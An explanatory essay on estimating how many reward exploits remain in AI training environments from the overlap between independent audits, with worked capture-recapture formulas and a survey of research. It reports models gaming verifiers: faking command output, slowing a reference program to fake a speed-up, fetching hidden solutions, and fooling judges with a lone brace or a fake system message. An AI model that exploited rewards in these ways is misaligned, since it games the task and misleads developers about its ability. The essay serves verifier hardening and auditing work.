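# Estimating how many reward exploits remain from the overlap between independent audits

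## Reward exploits, audits and what overlap can reveal

Capture-recapture is a family of statistical methods for estimating how many things exist when every search misses some. Biologists use it to count fish and ducks, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects a review missed. Some of the tasks used to train AI models have flaws that give full reward for work the model didn't do. Capture-recapture may also help developers estimate how many of these flaws they have missed.

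In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. An *environment* consists of the task, the workspace in which the model acts and the code that scores the attempt. Developers use environments to test finished models as well as to train new ones. The *verifier* is the part of the environment that checks the result and assigns the reward. For programming tasks, it is usually a test suite, a set of small programs that run the model's code and compare its output with the expected output. When no program can check an answer, a second language model may judge it.

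A *reward exploit* is a way to earn the reward without doing the intended task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model has to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes, and a standard command must then list all three. A model can replace the command with a short script that prints the three sizes, and the verifier gives full reward even though no display exists. Models also got past this verifier with empty software packages that had the right names, and with a dummy process made to look like the display server. These count as three reward exploits because fixing any one of them leaves the other two open. Repeated attempts that all replace the command count as one exploit, however many there are.

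### Why developers want to know how many remain

An exploit that a model occasionally finds can become a habit, because training strengthens whatever earns reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tracked this process in a small language model trained on mathematics problems with other models as judges. Some of the judges accept a single opening brace as a correct answer. By the time an exploit took hold in the main runs, the model had earned between 234 and 804 rewards from it. Exploits took hold only on hard problems. The training method compares eight attempts at the same problem, so when most honest attempts fail, one that fools the judge earns more reward than most of the others.

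Fixing the known exploits may not be enough. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit with a rule, much as a developer would patch it, and each time the model went on to exploit something else. However, they had first taught the model a small dose of every exploit, because it rarely produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses). Without that teaching, it exploited nothing in 300 steps of training. The runs are good evidence of what happens when several exploits are within a model's reach, but they don't show how often that is the case.

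Reward exploits may do more damage than wasting a training run. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on one such run, cites a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that models which learned exploits in production coding environments went on to misbehave more widely, including by committing sabotage. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, add that exploitable environments also make tests of a model's ability inaccurate, since a model can score well on work it cannot do. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) covers environments whose tests served as the reward, but makes no claim about how the flaws affected the models.

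Auditing environments before training starts can catch flaws before a model learns from them, but audits miss some. The *Avalon-M1* team audited its environments beforehand and still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One coding environment exposed the correct solution through the project's version history, and another revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Other environments were broken rather than exploitable, such as those with empty problem statements, so 305 is not a count of missed exploits. Still, the fixes suggest that a completed audit is weak evidence that an environment is free of flaws.

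How many exploits remain also affects what a developer should do next. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, a column on measuring security, makes this point about software vulnerabilities, starting from the security writer Bruce Schneier's question of whether they are sparse or dense. Removing one flaw out of six makes a system noticeably safer, but removing one out of six thousand makes no detectable difference. Similarly, if an environment's exploits are sparse, that favours patching the ones the audit found and going ahead with training. If they are dense, it probably makes more sense to rebuild the verifier or drop the environment.

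### What two searches can tell

The number of exploits found in one search is not enough to tell whether exploits are sparse or dense. Twenty finds could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. A second, separate search makes it much easier to tell which.

An *auditor* is any separate source of finds. It can be a team of human testers, a model prompted or trained to look for exploits, or a training run whose records people read afterwards. The *overlap* is the set of exploits that more than one auditor found.

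Suppose two auditors search the same environment without seeing each other's notes, and each finds 20 exploits. If 18 exploits appear on both lists, few probably remain undiscovered. If only one does, many probably remain. The second auditor didn't know what the first had found, so the share of the first list that she rediscovers is a measure of how thorough she is. If she rediscovers 18 of the 20, she seems to find about nine in ten of the exploits in the environment, which would make her own list nearly complete. If she rediscovers one, she seems to find about one in twenty, which would make her 20 exploits a small part of several hundred.

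The number of exploits found is misleading on its own here. The two auditors who disagree have more left to find than the two who agree, even though they have already found 39 different exploits between them, compared with 22.

Researchers use the same reasoning to estimate the size of groups that have no complete register. *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes a team that handed out 1,274 winter hats in eight cities and later interviewed people at places where drug users gather. Interviewees who had received a hat counted as reached twice. The smaller the overlap between two such lists, the more the estimated population exceeds the number of people on them.

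This estimate assumes that the second auditor is as likely to find an exploit the first auditor found as one the first auditor missed. Unequal catchability can break that assumption. When some exploits are much easier to find than others, both auditors find the easy ones, and the large overlap suggests that few exploits remain even if both missed many hard ones. Dependence between auditors can also break it, since two models that search in similar ways will tend to find and miss the same exploits. However, *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can rediscover known security bugs, found that different models' blind spots overlap only in part.

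### From ducks to design reviews

Accounts differ on who first used the method. *Estimating Abundance in Animal and Plant Populations* (2021), an ecology textbook, credits John Graunt, who estimated the population of London this way in 1662. Thorpe, in *Mark-Recapture Methods*, a review of fisheries research, repeats a claim that Laplace used it to estimate the population of France in 1783. The simplest version is usually named after C.G.J. Petersen, a Danish fisheries biologist who marked plaice in the late nineteenth century, but he may not deserve the credit. Thorpe describes the plaice experiment as an attempt to measure how many fish died, and Goudie and Goudie (2007), in *Who captures the marks for the Petersen estimator?*, discuss the claim that Petersen never used the estimate. Dahl's work in Norway about twenty years later is a clearer example of the method. He clipped a fin from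 brown trout in a small lake, spread the fish around the lake again, and netted it a second time to see what fraction of the catch was marked.

Lincoln (1930), in *Calculating Waterfowl Abundance on the Basis of Banding Returns*, applied the idea to all the wild ducks of North America. The US Bureau of Biological Survey, where Lincoln was a biologist, put numbered bands on ducks' legs, and hunters made the second catch. In his example, the Bureau bands 5,000 ducks, and hunters shoot and report 600 of them, or 12 per cent, in the next season. If hunters report killing about 5 million ducks in total that season, those should also be about 12 per cent of the population, which gives a population of about 42 million.

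Lincoln's real figures were close to his invented ones. Between 1920 and 1926 the banding stations marked 17,449 birds, and hunters returned just under 12 per cent of the bands in the first season. But Lincoln had banded about a thousand ducks during the shooting season at a club in prime hunting country in Illinois, and more than 24 per cent of those bands came back. These ducks were about twice as easy to "catch" as the average duck. If he had used only them in his worked case, his estimate would have fallen from 42 million to about 21 million, even though the number of ducks was the same. This error comes from unequal catchability, and it should worry an auditor because it makes the estimate too low.

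The same method can be applied to software review if several people read the same design separately and write down the faults they find. One reader's list takes the place of the banded animals, and another's takes the place of the second catch. Eick and colleagues introduced this use of the method in 1992, and Vander Wiel and Votta (1993) took it further at AT&T Bell Labs in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*. According to Geer, the existing practice there was to require each reviewer to find between a minimum and a maximum number of faults per page. A count made under such a quota provides very little information about what the reviewers missed, because the quota largely fixes the count in advance.

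Some faults are harder to spot than others, and some reviewers are better at spotting them. Nobody can control these differences in a real review or run enough reviews to measure their effect, so Vander Wiel and Votta simulated reviews instead. Their preferred estimate performed satisfactorily when they sorted the faults into a few groups of similar difficulty, but could perform poorly when they did not.

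As late as 2015, Geer knew of nobody who had tried these techniques on undiscovered security vulnerabilities. As a first attempt, he proposed commissioning three or more independent penetration tests of the same target. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Alternatively, he suggested giving the same software to three or more firms for static analysis, in which programs inspect code without running it. He acknowledged that this would be difficult because vulnerabilities range from trivial to nearly impossible to find, the people who look for them differ widely in skill, and the best of them tend not to talk about their work.

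Geer's minimum of three is sensible. With only two lists, overlap from thorough searching looks the same as overlap from auditors thinking alike. A third list helps somewhat to tell them apart, and the Afghan researchers cite the same advantage for using at least three. Geer's proposal is also the closest precedent for applying the idea to reward exploits, since a model that attacks a verifier does much the same job as a penetration tester.

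### Where the method stands for reward exploits

Much of the data needed for such an estimate now exists. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three leading models look for exploits in 1,860 tasks and confirmed 331 exploitable environments. They published 3,632 successful attempts, each labelled with the model that made it, but did not estimate what all three models had missed.

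Four searches of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no capture-recapture estimate of reward exploits. One may still have been published, since the searches did not cover the wider web, and AI companies may have unpublished estimates. The case for the method therefore has to rest on related work, such as software inspection and wildlife counts.

The closest related statistical method, from *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), helps a developer decide when to stop testing. It puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, but it doesn't estimate how many such kinds remain. That chance can be tiny even when many remain, provided each is rare in ordinary use. The limit may be all a developer needs for deployment, but it is less reassuring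 for training because it applies to one fixed system. Training keeps changing the model in whatever direction earns more reward, so an exploit that turns up once in ten thousand attempts at the start may become more common.

*Context Engineering* (2026) applies the two-list estimate to work with AI systems, though to document review and not to verifiers. It makes the calculation after the fact, from one review that found no defects and another that found 12. The basic method gives no answer when there is no overlap, so the paper uses a corrected version, which puts the total at 12. That figure is just the second reviewer's own count. It doesn't show that the second review found everything, because a review that finds nothing can't test how thorough another one was.

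## The estimate from two audits

Suppose a team of human testers finds 24 reward exploits in an environment. An *exploit-seeking model*, one prompted or trained for the same task, finds 30 without seeing the team's list. Twelve exploits appear on both lists. The numbers are invented, but they are enough to work through the whole method. Every exploit in the environment belongs in one of four cells:

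| | Model found it | Model missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans found it** | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| **Humans missed it** | 18 | ? | ? |
| **Total** | 30 | ? | N |

Each cell corresponds to one *capture history*, the record of which auditors found an exploit. Together, the two auditors found 42 different exploits (12 + 12 + 18). The developer wants to know the number in the fourth cell, which is how many exploits both auditors missed.

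### Filling in the empty cell

The model rediscovered 12 of the humans' 24 exploits, which suggests that it found about half of the exploits in the environment. It found 30, so there should be 60, of which 18 are still unseen.

In symbols, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, m is the number of exploits on both, and N is the unknown total. Setting the share rediscovered, m/n1, equal to the share of all exploits found, n2/N, and rearranging gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

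N = (n1 × n2) / m = (24 × 30) / 12 = 60

The estimate is the same whichever list comes first. The humans found 12 of the model's 30 exploits, or 40 per cent. If the 24 they found in all are also 40 per cent of the total, the total is 60. The auditors don't have to be equally good.

There is another way to reach the same answer, which goes straight to the empty cell. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, set out the probabilities for two independent inspectors. If the humans find any given exploit with probability p1 and the model with probability p2, then:

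- both find it with probability p1 × p2
- only the humans find it with probability p1 × (1 − p2)
- only the model finds it with probability (1 − p1) × p2
- neither finds it with probability (1 − p1) × (1 − p2)

Multiply the two "only" probabilities together and divide by the "both" probability, and what remains is (1 − p1) × (1 − p2), the probability of the empty cell. Doing the same with the counts therefore estimates how many exploits are in it:

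missed by both = (found only by humans × found only by model) / found by both = (12 × 18) / 12 = 18

*On the Population Size Estimation from Dual-record System* (2015) gives the estimate in both forms. The second makes it easier to see that exploits only one auditor found raise the estimate and those both found lower it.

### Chapman's correction

Because m is in the denominator, an overlap that is too small by chance raises the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. If there are 60 exploits, lists of 24 and 30 will share 12 on average, but a particular pair of lists could easily share 9 or 15. An overlap of 9 gives an estimate of 80, which is 20 too high, while an overlap of 15 gives 48, which is only 12 too low. Averaged over many pairs of audits like these, the estimate is somewhat too high.

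Chapman published a correction in 1951 that removes most of this bias:

N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (25 × 31) / 13 − 1 ≈ 58.6

This leaves about 17 unseen exploits instead of 18. The correction matters less as the overlap grows. Dahl marked 109 trout and later netted 177, of which 57 had marks. *The Petersen-Estimator (and much more) for Two-Sample Capture-Recapture Studies* (Schwarz, 2025) estimates 338 fish with or without the correction.

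In *Assessment of bias and precision among simple closed population mark-recapture estimators*, Dettloff compared four two-sample formulas on simulated populations of known size, with 10,000 simulations for each sample size. Chapman's formula did best on both bias and variability. On average it never overestimated the total, but it greatly underestimated it when the samples were very small. The simulations confirmed a rule that the bias stays under 2 per cent if n1 × n2 is at least four times the true total. The invented example easily meets this condition, since its product is 720 and the threshold is 240. Dettloff acknowledges that nobody can strictly apply the rule without already knowing the total. Schwarz gives a version that an auditor can check, which requires more than seven shared finds.

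Chapman's formula strictly applies when both sample sizes are fixed in advance, but auditors usually look for as many exploits as they can. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, used overlap to estimate how many causes and effects people recognise, with a formula by Webster and Kemp that assumes this kind of open-ended search. Webster and Kemp's formula gives 62.6 for the invented example, only four exploits more than Chapman's. Schwarz argues that differences between formulas are usually much smaller than the errors from failed assumptions, so an auditor can use Chapman's formula and spend the effort on the assumptions.

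### How wide the interval is

Chapman's estimate has a standard error, which measures how much it would vary by luck if the same auditors could repeat their searches. Its square, the variance, is:

variance = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / [(m + 1)² (m + 2)] = (25 × 31 × 12 × 18) / (13² × 14) ≈ 70.8

The standard error is the square root of this variance, about 8.4. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 42 to 75. The auditors have already found 42 exploits, so the lower end would mean that none remain.

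Schwarz advises against this symmetric interval. The estimate is much more likely to be far too high than far too low, so the interval should extend further upwards. The standard error also tends to be too small when the estimate is too low. Suppose again that there are 60 exploits, but that the lists happen to share 15. Chapman's estimate is then 47.4 with a standard error of 4.9, and the interval runs from about 38 to 57, which excludes the true number. The lower end is also impossible, because the two lists contain 39 different exploits.

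A better interval treats the exploits already seen as certain and applies the uncertainty only to the unseen ones. It also works on a logarithmic scale, which means multiplying and dividing the unseen count by some factor instead of adding and subtracting. If S is the number seen and f is the estimated number unseen, then:

C = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + variance / f²))

interval = S + f/C to S + f × C

Here S is 42, f is 16.6 and C is about 2.55, so the interval runs from about 49 to 84. In the unlucky case with 15 shared finds, it runs from about 42 to 63, which includes the true total of 60. Schwarz's software takes the logarithm of the total instead of the unseen count. That gives about 44 to 78 for the original example, but the lower end of such an interval can still fall below the number seen.

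The interval for the total is 49 to 84 exploits. The developer already has 42 of them, so anywhere from about 7 to 42 may remain. From twelve shared finds, she can conclude that some exploits probably remain, but not whether the audits missed a handful or as many as they found. This range accounts only for chance in the searches, not for the possibility that some of the assumptions are wrong.

### What the estimate assumes

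**The set of exploits stays the same.** Statisticians call this a *closed population*. The effect of breaking it depends on what changes between the audits, as Schwarz shows for fish, and the same algebra works for exploits:

- If half of the 60 exploits disappear at random before the model starts, its list and the overlap both halve. The estimate is still 60, which is right for the date of the first audit.
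- If a change to the verifier adds 20 exploits and the model finds half of them, its list grows to 40. The estimate becomes 80, which is right for the date of the second audit.
- If both things happen, the estimate is 100, although the environment never had more than 60 exploits at either audit.

The most likely change is that developers patch what the first audit found. If they fix half of the humans' 24 exploits before the model starts, the model should find 24 exploits and share only 6 with the humans. The estimate is then 96, even though the environment now has only 48. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study in seven Cambodian cities, warns that children who entered or left the area between its two counts would also inflate its estimate. Developers who want to use the estimate should therefore wait until both audits are over before patching, or give the second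 auditor an unpatched copy.

**The lists and the matching are correct.** Every find must be a real exploit, each auditor must list it only once, and the developer must recognise it when it appears on both lists. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (2020) includes all of these among the method's assumptions. If the developer overlooks two of the 12 matches, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate rises from 60 to 72. If she wrongly matches two pairs of different exploits, it falls to about 51. False finds also raise the estimate. If six of the exploits that only the model reported do not work, the correct estimate is 48 instead of 60.

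Gadrich and Katriel show that matching is unnecessary if the same two inspectors examine many items. Instead of the overlap, they use how closely the two inspectors' counts rise and fall together from item to item. But this needs a lot of data. In their simulations with an average of 10 defects per item, the estimates still had a standard deviation of about 2.5 after 100 items. They also assume that every item has the same expected number of defects, which seems unlikely for environments that differ in quality.

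**The auditors are independent.** Whether one auditor finds an exploit must not affect the other's chance of finding it. If the model has read the humans' notes, it will probably rediscover more of their exploits, and the estimate will be too low. If someone gives it the humans' list and asks for something new, it will rediscover fewer, and the estimate will be too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes how the first problem can arise unintentionally. The hospital doctors who record a diagnosis in one database are often also responsible for reporting it to the others, so a case in one is more likely to appear in the rest.

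You can't tell from two lists whether this has happened. *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) calls the assumption impossible to verify from the data. The lists supply three counts (exploits found by both, by only the humans, and by only the model), and the estimate uses all three to work out three unknowns (N, p1 and p2), so no data is left to test the answer. The counts in the example fit 18 missed exploits if the auditors are independent, but they fit 36 just as well if the auditors tend to find the same ones.

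Adegbenro (2026), in *What Prediction Markets Can See*, ran into this problem with two automated searches of 2,000 betting contracts for any about Africa or Latin America. A keyword search found 49, a classifier that judged meaning found 56, and 30 were on both lists. Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 90.9, with a symmetric interval of about 78 to 104, so about 16 relevant contracts should be among the 1,925 that neither search flagged. But the two searches tended to find the same contracts, which makes the estimate too low, and Adegbenro does not treat it as a reliable total. Reading the 26 contracts that only the classifier had found was more useful. All but two concerned sports or fell outside the study's scope, and the one relevant political contract among them led back to a known bug. Auditors can likewise read the exploits that only one of them found to learn what kind the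 other tends to miss.

**At least one auditor finds every exploit equally easily.** The other can find some exploits more easily than others without biasing the estimate. Suppose 30 of the 60 exploits are easy for humans and 30 are hard, and the humans find 18 of the easy ones and 6 of the hard ones. If the model finds half of each kind, it rediscovers 9 of the 18 and 3 of the 6. That makes 12 shared finds, and the estimate is still exactly 60, because the model rediscovers half of the humans' list even though most of that list is easy exploits.

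The estimate is biased when exploits vary in how easy they are to find for both auditors, and what is easy for one is related to what is easy for the other. If the model does better on exploits that are easy for humans, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low, while if it does better on those that are hard for humans, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. There is no bias when the two auditors' difficulties are unrelated, which is why Schwarz recommends using different methods for the two samples. The estimate also excludes exploits that neither auditor could ever find.

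A developer can largely secure the first two of these four assumptions by freezing the environment and checking the lists carefully. The other two are harder to secure. If they fail, it is most likely because both auditors found the same easy exploits, which makes the estimate too low. An estimate of 60 is therefore better read as "probably at least about 60" than as a best guess, if the first two assumptions hold.

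### Few shared finds, or none

The estimate becomes very unstable when the overlap is small. The table keeps the lists at 24 and 30 exploits and changes only the number they share:

| Shared finds | Different exploits seen | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman | Chapman's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 42 | 60 | 59 | 8 |
| 6 | 48 | 120 | 110 | 29 |
| 3 | 51 | 240 | 193 | 74 |
| 2 | 52 | 360 | 257 | 115 |
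| 1 | 53 | 720 | 387 | 208 |
| 0 | 54 | undefined | 774 | 528 |

The two audits share only one find, so the estimate depends on a single judgement about whether two reports describe the same exploit. If the developer decides they don't, Chapman's estimate doubles from 387 to 774.

With no shared finds, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate requires dividing by zero. Chapman's formula gives 774, but this isn't really an estimate, because it is the highest value the formula can produce for lists of 24 and 30, whatever the environment contains. If there were 1,000 exploits, the formula would give a little over 500 on average. The symmetric interval around 774 isn't useful either, since it starts below zero.

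Schwarz describes an alternative, proposed by Bell in 1974, that estimates the population as the size at which an empty overlap would have a 50 per cent chance of occurring. For lists of 24 and 30, this gives about 1,065 exploits, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 220 to 28,000. Schwarz doubts that such an imprecise result has much practical use. The lower end is still informative, because two independent auditors would be unlikely to share no findings if there were only 100 exploits. But an empty overlap can also mean that the auditors looked in different places. If the humans attacked only the test suite and the model attacked only the judging model, they would share no findings even if each had found nearly everything in its own area. The developer needs to rule that out before concluding that exploits are dense, most obviously by running another audit that covers both areas.

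The zero-overlap calculation in *Context Engineering* is also flawed because the side that found no defects was the AI model that had written the document, not a second auditor. With no finds on one side, Chapman's formula just returned the other side's 12, and the variance formula gives zero, as if that total were certain. The paper rightly describes the interval as extremely wide, but it still counts the estimate of 12 as strong evidence that a single audit pass is not enough.

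## How people, exploit-seeking models and training runs find exploits

Whether two auditors find the same exploits depends largely on what they can see and how they search. A person reading a verifier's code, a model told to cheat and a model in ordinary training search very differently. They also leave different records, which affects whether a developer can work out the overlap.

### Human reviewers

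There is little published evidence on how well people find reward exploits. Barber and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI companies and start-ups that build environments. The interviewees consistently called robustness against reward exploits the most important mark of quality, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". But the industry keeps most of its work private, and the article gives no figures for how many exploits a reviewer finds or misses.

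Public reports are the next best source. Zhong and colleagues collected eight exploits of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from two public discussions. Human researchers had proposed all eight, and models had not used them in the wild. All are variations on tampering with software that the verifier later relies on. The team also collected 15 exploits of KernelBench, which asks for fast programs that run on graphics processors. Eleven of these interfere with how the verifier measures speed or correctness, and most of the rest rely on predictable test data. Some of the 15 came from trained models, so the list isn't purely human.

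A public report usually describes the exploit that worked and leaves out the hours spent, the ideas that failed and the parts of the verifier nobody examined. People also have little reason to publish an exploit that someone else has already reported, so second reports are probably rare even when many people have found the same exploit. An estimate from two sets of public reports would therefore tend to be too high, because the reports understate the overlap. Developers who use human auditors should ask each one to write down everything they find, including exploits they assume others know about.

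*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* gives an example of exploits that remained after a large human effort. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, or about half an hour per task, and repaired or retired 480 of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic, then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them, and found exploits in 23. One of its solutions was just a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. The engineers were trying to make the benchmark cleaner as well as harder to game, and there is no count of the exploits they removed, so the result doesn't show what share they missed.

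### Exploit-seeking models

The June 2026 study by Zhong and colleagues describes an automated search for exploits that runs three models in a loop. One attacks the verifier, a second patches any exploit the first finds, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the patched verifier still accepts real solutions. The attacker gets up to three attempts per round and sees summaries of its failed attempts before trying again. If all three attempts fail, the loop stops, and Zhong and colleagues count the verifier as robust against that attacker.

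Alternating rounds of attack and patching is a good way to repair a verifier, but the results are hard to use in an overlap estimate. Each successful patch removes the exploit that the last round found, so two rounds should never find the same one. Attempts within a round aren't independent either, because later ones avoid what has already failed. A usable overlap would need several attackers working separately on unpatched copies of the verifier.

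The stopping rule is also lenient. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of finding an exploit on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, three in a row would fail 73 per cent of the time. On KernelBench, one version of the loop stopped at the second round. Its attacker was Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model that couldn't see the verifier's code, and the tasks didn't share patches. When two stronger models attacked the patched verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 76 to 20 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.7's stayed at 61 per cent.

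That version of the loop was *blind*. A blind auditor sees only the task and the workspace, as a model in training normally does, while a *source-aware* auditor can also read the verifier's code. When the same weak attacker had source access, the loop kept finding exploits for longer, stopping at the eighth round. Afterwards, neither stronger model got past the verifier without hints.

In one KernelBench task, the reward depends on how much faster the model's program runs than a reference program. A source-aware attacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the verifier reported a speed-up of nearly 94,000 times. Source-aware attackers used this exploit twice, while none of 49 blind attempts on the same task did, although a blind attacker could in principle have thought of it.

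Forty-nine failures are compatible with a catchability of up to about 6 per cent per attempt (at the 95 per cent confidence level), so a training run that makes many thousands of attempts might still succeed. The comparison is also not entirely fair to the blind attackers. The number of attempts behind the two successes is not given, and those successes happened inside the loop, where earlier patches may already have closed the easier routes. Still, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found something similar on newer tasks. Two of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and one of 67 in a scientific counterpart had exploits, and only attackers that had read the verifier found them.

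An auditor can also find many more exploits if it sees part of the correct solution. In the paper's main test, Sonnet 5.5 saw the first 30 lines of the correct fix for a programming task and had to write a different patch that passed the tests. It found exploits in 28, 29 and 28 of 49 tasks in three separate runs, compared with 14, 18 and 15 without those lines. In the runs without them, 28 of the 91 patches that passed the tests were the correct fix and not exploits, so someone has to compare each reported exploit with a real solution.

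The first three runs had similar totals but did not find exploits in all the same tasks. Together they found exploits in 35 tasks, of which 21 turned up in all three runs, eight in two and six in only one. A single run therefore missed about a fifth of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, found exploits in only 11 tasks with the same instructions. These figures count exploitable tasks, not separate exploits, but they show how much an audit's result depends on the auditor.

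*Investigating reward hacking*, a report by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35 per cent of those in the test. They might have found fewer if the problem descriptions hadn't contained disguised hints. With a few exceptions, fine-tuning made models more reliable at exploits they could already find. If that holds more widely, training an auditor on known exploits will raise the catchability of easy exploits more than it helps the auditor find new ones.

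Models also miss exploits that people find. On Terminal-Bench, the full loop cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent when it attacked without help, but only from 50 to 39 per cent when it had instructions for the eight human exploits. Zhong and colleagues say that the publicly reported exploits include creative leaps that agents currently miss. These results are consistent with that, although instructions would help an attacker whether a person or a model had found the exploit.

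Deliberately corrupting correct answers can reveal verifier flaws that an exploit-seeking model misses. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* corrupted the correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks in known ways, such as rescaling them or adding noise, and ran them through the verifiers. Five verifiers accepted results that were clearly wrong. An exploit-seeking model with up to an hour per task had finished four of those five tasks and failed to cheat on any of the four. It was looking for shortcuts, whereas most of these verifiers were too tolerant of inaccurate answers.

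The main advantage of exploit-seeking models is that a developer can log every attempt, including the failures, and rerun the same search. She then knows how much effort went into each list of exploits, which she rarely knows for human reviewers.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a large language model, describes combining this kind of search with checks during training. Before training, an exploit-seeking model searched the environments, guided by examples from earlier experiments. It found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training, and they patched the environments and repeated the search until it found nothing. They still checked the training records regularly, because the model in training might find something the search had missed. Using these examples makes sense for security, but it would also push the search towards exploits that training had already revealed,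 which would make an estimate based on overlap too low.

### Training runs

A model in training normally has no instructions to cheat, and it finds an exploit by chance in one of its many attempts. *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports a training experiment that used the test's verifier as the reward. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judging model and led it to accept them. Adding one more check to the verifier stopped this.

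Large-scale training can be a powerful way to search for exploits. The *Avalon-M1* team examined its training records every one to three days, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 environments each time. It called the model in training "the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of flaw first appeared in the model's attempts rather than in code review. The records contain every attempt, but someone still has to recognise which ones are exploits. The team searched for known warning signs, looked for large clusters of identical scores and examined the three best sessions from each environment in detail. These checks could all miss an exploit that earned a middling reward in an unfamiliar way.

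Constant repairs during the run also led to new finds, because closing one exploit often pushed the model towards another. After the team removed solutions from the version history of one set of programming tasks, 24 of 66 sessions fetched them from the internet instead. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. But the repairs kept changing the environments, so the exploits were no longer a closed population, which makes it harder to estimate how many remain.

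Other training runs find very few exploits. EleutherAI tried many variations of reinforcement learning on smaller Qwen models, which learned to use exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look. Without being asked, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 per cent, even though both had found about 35 per cent when asked. A training run therefore shows which exploits a model tends to use, and these may be far fewer than it can find.

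### Which exploit a run finds first

Training can strengthen an exploit only if the model produces it and the verifier accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied these two rates to predict which exploit a model would learn first:

exposure = responses per training step × rate at which the model produces the exploit × rate at which the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, exposure is the number of rewards the exploit should earn in each step at the start of training.

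The researchers measured both rates beforehand for 14 known patterns, such as a lone brace or an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. To measure acceptance, they submitted each pattern to a judge as the answer to 471 problems. To measure production, they sampled 4,000 responses from the starting model for each level of difficulty. They had taught the model each pattern at a dose of 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the training examples, and they rotated the doses between runs, so the same judge graded models that favoured different patterns. They counted an exploit as having taken hold when its share of the model's test answers rose by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

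Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges in total. In all 12, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest judge acceptance rate in six runs and the highest model production rate in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither rate.

Six further runs used only two taught patterns each, which the researchers chose so that exposure would disagree with one of the two rates. Exposure named the winner every time. These are the figures for two of the runs:

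| Run | Pattern | Model produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure | First to take hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| A | Empty explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Empty explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In run A, the judge accepted the losing pattern more often than the winning one. In run B, the model produced the losing pattern more often.

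This is strong evidence for the prediction in one small model, but the researchers could only detect patterns they already knew, and a larger model might find others. The result suggests why a source-aware auditor and a training run can produce such different lists. The auditor can report any answer the verifier would accept, including ones the model in training would almost never produce.

### Why a run's silence is weak evidence

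A run usually settles on one exploit. Exploits took hold only 14 times across the 12 runs, although the model had learned a dose of all 14 patterns before each run. In all 14 cases, the exploit had an exposure of at least 1.92. On hard problems, there were ten other cases where a pattern had an exposure above that level but did not take hold, and in nine of them a pattern with a higher exposure took hold in the same run. A developer who looked only at which exploits had taken hold would have missed these nine, even though the model was producing them and the judge was accepting them.

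As the winning exploit spreads, it replaces responses that might have tried something else. Because training compares attempts at the same problem, a different exploit then gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the winning one. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second exploit took hold between 10 and 130 steps after the first and eventually replaced it.

The hidden exploits can be close to taking hold. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had taken hold before, and another took hold only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Exploits can also stay hidden on easy problems, where patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold.

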